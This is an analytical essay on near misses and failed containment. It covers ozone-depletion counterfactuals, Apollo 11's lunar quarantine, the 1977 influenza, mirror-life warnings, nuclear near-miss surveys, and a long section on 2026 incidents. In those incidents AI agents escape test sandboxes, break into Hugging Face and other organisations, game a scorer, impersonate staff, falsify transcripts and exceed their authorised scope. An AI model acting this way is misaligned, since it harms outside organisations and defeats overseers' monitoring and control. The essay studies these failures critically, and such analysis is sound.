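In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues used a computer model to estimate what the Montreal Protocol prevented. They simulated the atmosphere to 2065, with unregulated production of ozone-depleting substances growing by 3 percent a year. The model linked chemistry, radiation and air movement, so a loss of ozone could change temperatures and winds, which in turn affected the ozone.

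By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. The polar holes lasted all year. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air there had become cold enough for reactions like those that now cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of sunburn-causing radiation in the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled.

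The global average ozone level in 1980 was about 300 Dobson units, so a loss of 67 percent would leave about 100, below the 220 that scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic hole. *Introduction: Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* (Drollette, 2023) quotes an interview in which Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who helped explain the hole, similarly says that without controls, an ozone hole would have covered the whole planet by 2050.

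These results show how much harm CFCs could have done, but not how likely that harm was. The simulation has production growing 3 percent a year, or tenfold between 1987 and 2065, and assumes that people would have allowed this even as their sunburn got worse every decade. Some government would surely have acted before then, but it is less certain that enough governments would have acted together, or in time, because the gases last so long. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work as well as it has.

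### Ten times faster

Suppose CFC production had followed the same course from 1930 but ten times faster, while atmospheric science kept its actual pace. By mid-1935, companies would have produced as much as they actually did by 1985. If production had then followed the path in the model, it would have reached the model's 2065 level in 1943. Air would still have taken several years to carry the gases into the stratosphere, so the worst ozone losses might have come around 1950, more than 20 years before Molina and Rowland's warning.

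A less extreme version starts the acceleration in 1974, after the warning was published. Production would then reach the model's 2065 level in early 1983, two years before Farman's report. Some of the ozone loss would not yet have happened, but the gases that would cause it would already be in the air.

Neither version is realistic. People could not have bought refrigerators and spray cans that fast, and scientists would have discovered a faster loss sooner because it would have been easier to see. They would not necessarily have explained it or agreed on a remedy any sooner. Governments agreed on the treaty 28 months after the report of the hole, which was quick by diplomatic standards. If companies had produced CFCs ten times as fast, they would have made about 23 years' worth in that time.

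## Keeping organisms contained: Apollo 11, the 1977 influenza and mirror life

Companies sold CFCs for decades before anyone suspected they were harmful, but NASA heard warnings about microbes from the Moon years before anyone could go there. In 1962 Carl Sagan, then a little-known astronomer, argued that lunar soil might contain living organisms. Most scientists thought nothing could live there, but according to Prologue Magazine, which the US National Archives publishes, no politician wanted to take even a remote risk that germs from the Moon would kill everyone on Earth. Congress therefore paid for the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, where NASA could isolate returning astronauts, spacecraft and rocks.

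As late as July 1964, the plans for the laboratory did not include a quarantine, according to a chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002). Many of the people who would have to run the quarantine thought it unnecessary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from MARS?* (2023) quotes Aleck Bond, an engineering manager at NASA's Houston centre, who saw "practically no likelihood" of harmful bacteria in lunar material because of the vacuum and radiation on the Moon.

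An outside body, the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, oversaw the precautions. Its members came from NASA, the Public Health Service, the National Academy of Sciences and the departments of agriculture and the interior. The committee wanted a crane to lift the sealed capsule out of the Pacific and onto an aircraft carrier with the astronauts still inside. They would then travel to Houston in a sealed trailer and stay in quarantine until at least 21 days after their exposure to lunar material. Meanwhile, laboratory staff would expose animals and plants to lunar dust and watch for disease.

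### The open hatch

NASA rejected the sealed capsule because it endangered the crew. *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), NASA's history of its precautions, explains that the astronauts could not have survived the heat in a poorly ventilated capsule floating in tropical water. The ship's cranes had a limit of 32,000 pounds, but engineers expected the load to reach 44,000 pounds in a heavy swell. NASA decided instead that swimmers would open the hatch at sea and throw in isolation suits, and that a helicopter would take the astronauts to the ship.

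This left two openings, the hatch and the vents that blew cabin air outside after splashdown. A vent filter that stopped 99.9 percent of bacteria would have cut the airflow by about 83 percent. A fan powerful enough to compensate would have added about 470 pounds to the spacecraft, which NASA considered impractical.

NASA relied instead on cleaning the air during the flight home. The cabin air passed through chemical canisters about 180 times a day, and each pass removed at least 43 percent of the particles. Ten passes, or 80 minutes, would leave less than half a percent of the dust in the air, and the 63-hour journey allowed more than 400. But the calculation left out dust on surfaces, which was an argument error. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin found that lunar dust clung to every surface it touched and that their vacuum cleaner did not remove it very well.

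Some committee members had never trusted the plan. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences, suggested that swimmers attach a filter and fan to the vents from outside. NASA considered this too dangerous for the swimmers. Louis Locke, a pathologist at the Department of the Interior, pointed out that an astronaut who fell into the water would defeat much of the quarantine.

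When Apollo 11 splashed down on July 24, 1969, swimmers spread iodine disinfectant around the vents, but it could not affect microbes already in the air or the sea. The astronauts later found saltwater inside their isolation suits, so the suits may have leaked too.

Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, argues that NASA put likely risks to the astronauts ahead of unlikely risks to society. NASA's own history gives the same account, and adds that NASA staff knew the astronauts personally and did not believe in lunar germs. The choice to open the hatch rather than lift the sealed capsule is harder to defend if one counts expected deaths. Suppose that lifting the capsule had a one in a hundred chance of killing all three astronauts, an expected loss of 0.03 lives. Opening the hatch would have had a higher expected loss if it had more than about a one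 in 33 million chance of starting an epidemic that killed a million people. Nobody could estimate the chance of harmful lunar life that precisely, though many scientists would have put it lower than that.

### A laboratory that was not ready

Government advisers who visited the Houston laboratory in February 1969 found it far from ready. The official NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, available online from Apollo Explorer, describes equipment problems, too few technicians and incomplete training. A rehearsal that began in March exposed scores of further faults, some critical. IFLScience, a science news site, reports that Degroot found officials had known for almost a year about faults in the autoclaves, which sterilise equipment with steam, but did not have enough time to fix them.

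The committee certified the laboratory in June without checking the final repairs itself. Its inspectors had listed the changes they wanted, and NASA had certified that it made them. Officials signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before splashdown.

The laboratory's worst equipment was a vacuum chamber in which technicians handled the rocks through built-in gloves. On July 26 they suspected that one glove was leaking, but the suspected leak got no worse, so they opened the first box of rocks. They later taped a second glove over the damaged one. On July 31 it burst, and two technicians had to join the astronauts in quarantine.

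The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reports that, by Degroot's count, 24 workers were exposed to lunar material, and that the failures were largely hidden from the public. During the quarantine period, Time's article *Space* did report ten contamination alarms, most of them false, and a leak that sent four technicians into quarantine. But the National Research Council found that many other breaches went unreported. Staff who thought the Moon was sterile and knew the capsule had been opened at sea saw little reason to put up with the rules.

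The National Research Council called the quarantine a failure. It concluded that if the rocks had contained lethal microbes, they would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific and Houston. The Moon turned out to be lifeless, so Apollo 11, like Trinity, was not a physical near miss. The mission is still good evidence about the barriers, because investigators can identify the leaks without guessing what a microbe would have done next.

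### The end of the decade

President Kennedy had promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Vishniac complained that "the Apollo Program is moving at a pace which we can not stop," and that NASA was using this progress to set restrictions aside.

In April 1969 the committee's chairman, David Sencer of the Public Health Service, formally protested to NASA's administrator that opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine useless. Apollo Explorer reports that his committee had considered recommending a delay, but decided to ask for a vent filter on the first mission only if it would not delay the launch, and on every later mission. The danger would have been at least as great on the first flight, before anyone had tested a lunar rock, so only the schedule could justify the weaker request for that flight.

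The committee had also given up much of its power. By law, the Surgeon General could keep infectious material out of the country, and health and agriculture officials had at first insisted on final approval of anything that affected containment. After 18 months of negotiation, they agreed in August 1967 to take no action that might affect the lunar programme unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was one of those agencies, so it could veto any such action.

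A short delay might not have broken Kennedy's promise, since splashdown came 160 days before the end of 1969. But NASA planned to launch later missions two or three months apart, so the July launch left time for another attempt or two if the first landing failed. A delay would have used up some of that time.

The deadline was only one cause of the gaps in containment. NASA objected to lifting the sealed capsule because of heat and rough seas, and it had raised these objections by 1966, when there was more time to redesign the spacecraft. Its engineers might have resisted a heavy fan however much time they had. The deadline did more harm in Houston, where the National Research Council found wide agreement that five years had not been enough to plan, build and staff the laboratory properly. The deadline also made officials such as Sencer reluctant to insist.

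Schedule pressure had contributed to deaths in 1955, when the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within a day, under political pressure. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California contained live virus and caused 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026). Swedish researchers had already presented evidence that Salk's method did not reliably kill the virus, and regulators could not test every batch themselves. Delaying the vaccine would also have done harm, because polio was paralysing children every summer, whereas delaying Apollo 11 would have meant losing money and prestige.

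### The influenza that came back

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-eastern China. H1N1 had not circulated among people since 1957, when another type of influenza displaced it. The Soviet Union reported its own outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) in September, according to Dhawan and colleagues, or in December, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. The virus then spread around the world.

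Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass from person to person, but the genes of the 1977 virus were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950, so it could hardly have circulated unnoticed for the 27 years in between. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* also considers whether the virus had lain dormant in someone's body, but influenza has no known dormant phase. The virus had therefore most likely been kept in a laboratory freezer.

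The frozen virus may have escaped by accidentally infecting a laboratory worker, or researchers may have given it to volunteers as a live vaccine that they had not weakened enough. Many samples from the outbreak had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains, but others lacked it. Dhawan and colleagues therefore suggest that the virus may have escaped while vaccine work was still in progress.

The timing also points towards vaccine research. In 1976 a different H1N1 virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and the United States began a mass vaccination programme. Chinese or Soviet researchers may have responded by taking an old H1N1 strain out of storage. That would fit genetic evidence suggesting that the virus left storage about a year before anyone detected it.

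Experts had foreseen this kind of accident. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes a WHO meeting in April 1976 where experts urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the Fort Dix strain, because the vaccine virus might spread to people without immunity. The experts had heard that several researchers outside Western Europe were planning such vaccines. Their warning concerned a different strain from the one that returned, and they could not enforce it.

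Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that the virus had come from a laboratory. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza* also casts doubt on a laboratory origin, partly because the institution responsible should have admitted it by now. That argument is weak, because Russia took 13 years to admit that anthrax had escaped from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979. The leak killed at least 66 people, and officials had blamed contaminated meat. The sceptics' other evidence is a gene that resembles one from a 1947 strain, but viruses can swap genes in nature or in a laboratory, so the resemblance does not favour either explanation.

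A stored strain is by far the best explanation for the 1977 influenza, but nobody has shown which institution held it or how it got out. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* still describes the escape theory as unconfirmed.

If the 1977 influenza was an escape, it was a limited disaster rather than a near miss. A figure of 700,000 deaths worldwide is often quoted, but Dhawan and colleagues say only that estimates vary widely. Most of the excess deaths were among older people, who were the least likely to catch this virus. Another influenza type, H3N2, was also circulating and may have caused some of them. Even 700,000 deaths would be close to the toll of a bad year of ordinary influenza, and far below the tens of millions of deaths in the 1918 pandemic.

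The damage was limited mainly because people over about 25 had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957 and still had some immunity. Most of those who fell ill were young, and their illness was generally mild. The virus may also have been partly weakened. No public health measure stopped it, and its descendants were still causing seasonal influenza decades later.

A different strain could have done more harm. In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries received test kits that contained live H2N2 influenza, the type that caused the 1957 pandemic. H2N2 had stopped circulating in 1968, so nobody born since then was immune. American health officials and the WHO told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

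### A warning before the organism exists

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. All known proteins, for example, are built mainly from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make some of the reversed molecules, which are useful partly because the body breaks them down slowly, so they might make longer-lasting drugs. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

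In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Their article, "Confronting risks of mirror life," came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating them, and funders to say they would not pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that mirror bacteria would be safe. They did not ask for a ban on mirror-image molecules.

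Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota and the article's first author, gave up that goal after she learned of the danger.

Scientists discussed the warning in February 2025 at a meeting in Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering 50 years earlier. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held conferences on the warning later that year. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but this does not bind laboratories because the committee only advises governments.

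Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, objected in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are still a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. The signatories also want work on mirror molecules to continue, so he and they disagree partly about which research to restrict. This is hard to decide because progress with complex mirror molecules could make a mirror cell easier to build.

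The evidence is also indirect. The scientists inferred how a mirror bacterium would behave from experiments with separate molecules and general knowledge of immunity and ecology. Some of those inferences could be wrong, and a mirror bacterium might grow too poorly to spread. But building one to find out would mean taking the risk in dispute. A mistaken ban would prevent some research, most of which could be done in other ways, whereas a mistaken release might be irreversible. This argument for a ban is persuasive because whole mirror bacteria offer few known benefits. It would be weaker against a technology that could save many lives.

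### Who could say stop

Of the three, Apollo had the strongest formal outside check. Sencer's committee had legal authority behind it, met for more than three years and sent inspectors who found faults. But it could not act without NASA's agreement. When it protested most strongly, the launch was about three months away, Congress had already paid for the laboratory, and people around the world were expecting a landing.

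No outsider is known to have checked the work that released the 1977 virus. The WHO's experts warned of the general danger about a year beforehand, but they could not inspect laboratories in China or the Soviet Union and may not have known which one to worry about.

The mirror-life scientists raised their concerns before there was a launch date or a large institution whose future depended on success. They published their reasoning, so critics such as Zhu could examine it. Research funders can refuse to pay for a project, which is simpler than halting one that is nearly finished. But one funder's refusal does not bind others, and the estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away assumes a certain pace of research. If research moves faster, governments will have less time to agree on rules that apply to everyone.

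## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, and their makers learned of the largest break-ins only afterwards. The biologists who warned about mirror life, by contrast, could debate the risk before anyone had made the organism. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, running commands and using tools with little human direction. Before releasing a new model, companies test how well it can hack, usually in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no route to outside systems. They also switch off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse, so that they can measure its full ability. Safety then depends mainly on containment, as it did in the Apollo quarantine.

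### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces the attack to ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit a software flaw. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of the damage, and agents running a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells did the rest.

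Faults in the test helped cause the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox. They found flaws in an internal service they all used, and through it they reached the internet and one another.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent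 handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results the rest could use.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. If so, the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking anyone.

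Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It announced the attack on July 16. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face knew then that an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its data. On July 20 OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had left behind.

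Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already had several warnings. Agents posted their first message to one another on May 12. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to ExploitGym and the message board, but they advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages between agents meant.

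On July 19, an alert about a different incident finally exposed the attack. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, some of them using material that earlier agents had left there. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

### Claude, Gemini and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside testing environment had an internet connection it should not have had. The models had been told that they had no internet access and that their surroundings were simulated. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

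Anthropic nevertheless partly blames the models. They may have explained away evidence that the internet was real, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. They were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic published these conclusions before finishing its investigation, and had not yet determined how far the models had recognised that the systems were real. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the tests dated back to April and that a harmful software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

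The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on August 4. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, gives the institute's count as 10 of 122 test runs. The article also says that agents from Meta escaped a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems. This second-hand account deserves less weight than the companies' own reports.

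On September 20, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. A month later, in a test run by the safety company Trajectory Labs rather than Google, agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon targeted the website of Epoch AI, which researches AI progress. Trajectory Labs had told the agents to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to stop or give up.

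About 40 agents began searching Epoch's site for administrator passwords and test records. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours, and some posed as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs explained itself the next day and moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but several agents kept looking for the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents obtained no private data. Tom's Hardware adds that Gemini had targeted companies in safety tests before.

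| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Disclosure | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By Hugging Face, no later than July 16; by OpenAI, July 20 | July 16 and 21 | Stolen credentials, internal data and private source code | Hugging Face contained it; many test runs had already ended |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | Late July | July 30 | Unauthorised access; harmful package ran on 15 systems | Apparently the end of each test |
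| Claude Mythos 5 in UK tests | Before August 4 | Before August 4 | August 4 | Unauthorised actions on the internet | Unclear |
| OpenAI research model | September 20 | About September 20 | By September 25 | Limited internet access | OpenAI contained it and paused training |
| Gemini agents at Epoch AI | From October 20 | October 20 | On or after November 2 | Attempted intrusions and impersonation; no private data taken | Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on November 2 |

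### Detection lags and doubling times

OpenAI could have stopped the attack at its source, but it didn't connect its agents to the attack until nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems, a week after they had finished. The delay was 69 days if counted from the first message between agents on May 12, though some staff saw parts of the problem sooner. Anthropic's longest delay was about 12 to 17 weeks, depending on when in April the first breach took place.

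These lags matter more if AI systems change quickly in the meantime. One common measure of progress is the length of task that a model can complete at a set success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, both find that this length doubles about every four months. On that trend:

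growth during the lag = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Task length would grow by about 5 percent in nine days, nearly 50 percent in 69 days, and between 60 and 100 percent in Anthropic's 12 to 17 weeks. By this measure, the AI lags are short compared with the lag in the ozone case, because cumulative CFC production doubled several times before Molina and Rowland's warning.

By this comparison, a company that begins investigating a problem four months late is studying models with perhaps half the reach of the newest ones, so its picture of its models may be far out of date. OpenAI's report also describes an undetected problem that contributed to a later one. The research agents that set up a new message board on July 8 came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use.

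Doubling times are a poor guide to how fast an attack does damage. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on July 11 and were downloading its private code less than two days later. A nine-day lag was too long for that attack, and would have been too long even if AI progress had stopped in June. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect something worrying. It says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if they had been running in July, but it already knew the details of the incident when it tested the monitors.

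The detection lags cover only discovered incidents. The lag for any undiscovered incident is still growing, so the true average is probably longer. Five cases are too few to show a trend. The two most recent took about a day or less to detect, but by then people were already looking for such incidents.

### Pauses and resumptions

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it.

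OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1, though the company did not announce this until October 23. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI's own configuration mistakes, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

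On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The company probably lost more from this than from the training pause, since eleven days is less than a tenth of a four-month doubling time.

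Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal hacking tests. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. By August 31 it had resumed the tests and most of the training, with a monitor that can block an attempted escape and alert a person. It now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before they give it to a model. Trajectory Labs nevertheless set an impossible task in October, in a test that was not about hacking.

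Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. METR called for independent investigators to trace the root causes of such incidents, including any training that rewarded the behaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Faulty tests or lost control

Many security specialists would attribute these incidents to faulty test set-ups. In the TechRadar article *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an employee of the security firm Forescout argues that the underlying problem was the infrastructure around the models. The boundary set in the instructions differed from the one the network enforced, which is a familiar fault in systems that only people use.

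Much of the evidence fits the view that the agents' setup contributed to these incidents. Claude reached the internet through an open connection, so it did not have to bypass any barrier. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that probably could not be done, removed the usual safeguards and let them work for an unusually long time. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Those experiments were preliminary and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results, but spin alone is unlikely to explain such a large reduction.

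The set-ups do not fully explain what the agents did. In the British tests, the model was deliberately given internet access, but it still went beyond what it had permission to do. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, the Gemini agents had their built-in safeguards switched on, although they also had orders never to give up. Epoch has not independently confirmed which model they ran on.

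Both companies also found signs that training had encouraged the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind its research model, OpenAI saw agents probe forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on, sometimes earning rewards for it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The version from before this training behaved much less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Another AI model simulated all the systems, so the result shows that such training can produce this behaviour but not how often it does so in practice.

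Early reports suggested that the agents at Hugging Face were barely aware of what they were doing. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on its investigation and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things." METR's later evidence is better on this point because its researchers could read the agents' reasoning. The researchers found that some agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined it anyway.

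The strongest evidence that developers were losing track of their systems is what their staff missed or let pass. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue. Anthropic learned of its breaches because a competitor had published details of its own breaches. Anthropic also admits that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. This is time compression at a single company, and the freeze shows that managers can respond to it by slowing down.

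Whether the incidents were near misses depends on the catastrophe in question. They came close to a large attack through the software supply chain. Many developers build on what Hugging Face distributes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that the agents had come within reach of the systems that control the company's source code. The agents altered a private collection of code and drafted a change to it, which never went into use. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with anything it offers to the public. If they had, the harm could have spread to many other companies before anyone traced it.

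The agents were much further from causing mass deaths. They were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the published reports suggests that they tried to copy themselves elsewhere or keep working after their tests ended. To kill very many people, they would have needed a reason to attack something like a power grid or a hospital network, and the ability to do lasting damage there. Nobody has described a plausible way for these particular agents to get that far. The Hugging Face attack is better described as an accident precursor, in Gnoni, Marais and Saleh's sense, than as a near miss to a catastrophe of that size. On B-59, by contrast, a single order might have led to the use of a nuclear weapon.

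That is less comforting than it sounds, because OpenAI's own barriers played no part in stopping the agents. Hugging Face's defenders contained the attack, and many of the test runs had already ended on July 12 for reasons that METR could not establish. The agents' narrow goal also did much to limit the damage, just as the earlier vapour releases at Texas City did not explode because there was no spark. An agent whose goal required lasting control of outside systems would have had no reason to stop once it had achieved a test score.

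The record is also incomplete. METR's researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The researchers found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Since July it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If most of those cases were minor, it would still be accurate to describe these incidents as a precursor, but a few serious cases could change that.

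## How close the nuclear cases came: surveys and their critics

How close the AI agents of 2026 came to a catastrophe depends partly on which catastrophe is meant. The same is true of nuclear near misses. Some scholars who collect them ask how close anyone came to firing a single weapon, while others ask how close the world came to war, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same event.

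### What gets onto a list

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, describes 13 cases between 1962 and 2002. They used declassified documents, testimony and interviews to look for occasions when someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and misjudgement nearly led to it. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, and also the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought both sides had escalated there as a deliberate hedge and not by mistake.

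They did not apply that last rule consistently. Their list includes the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, when Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Dayan made the proposal deliberately, though it may have been unwise.

The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote its fact sheet for general readers and relied partly on other people's books. It campaigns against keeping missiles ready to launch on warning, and the false alarms it describes support that case. Tertrais (2017), a French strategic analyst, started out suspecting that the danger had been exaggerated. *“On the brink”—really?* reviews several dozen episodes that people had called dangerous, including 12 technical incidents.

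Baum and colleagues have the longest list, 60 incidents that might have threatened to become a nuclear war. Their dataset also includes the one nuclear war that happened, in 1945. They include accidents because an accidental explosion could look like an attack. They decline to say how close any incident came to nuclear war, because experts disagree.

Bennett's *Historical Case Study* sets out its criteria most fully. It lists 12 cases in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. A case qualifies if, for example, a top leader argued for the possible use of nuclear weapons in a high-level meeting about the use of force. Bennett adds 13 cases of possible accidental or unauthorised use. He would rather include cases that may later prove irrelevant than miss relevant ones, so he includes the 1961 Berlin crisis.

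| Survey | Cases | Main test for inclusion | Verdict on closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 13 | Use contemplated and nearly reached through misjudgement; no weapon accidents | Several came close, and luck helped |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | A selection | Incidents that illustrate the danger of errors | Errors are dangerous while missiles stay on alert |
| Tertrais | Several dozen | Episodes that others had called dangerous | Not so close to very distant, with rare exceptions |
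| Baum and colleagues | 60 | Might have threatened to become nuclear war | None given |
| Bennett | 12 and 13 | Written criteria, deliberately broad | Known cases give a lower bound on the risk |

The difference between 13 cases and 60 is therefore mostly due to different rules for inclusion. The longer list does not mean that Baum and colleagues think the danger was greater.

### Luck, disobedience and prudence

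Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often "in disobedience of protocol and political guidance." Benoît Pelopidas, one of the four, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

A clear example of disobedience on the Chatham House list comes from November 1962. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was to warn of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, received the calls and should have told London and Washington. He told nobody because he guessed, correctly, that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and broken his codes.

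But Penkovsky's CIA handler received the same signal and reported it, as the rules required. His superiors made further checks, which led to the capture and expulsion of an American diplomat but not to war. Cowell showed good judgement, but the case is poor evidence that only his disobedience prevented a disaster.

In several other cases on the list, the people who stopped the escalation were doing their jobs. Meir had the authority to refuse Dayan. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 checked the warnings against the sensors, and Russian officials did much the same in 1995. Disobedience could also make things worse, as when Soviet generals shot down Major Anderson's U-2 over Cuba without permission from Moscow.

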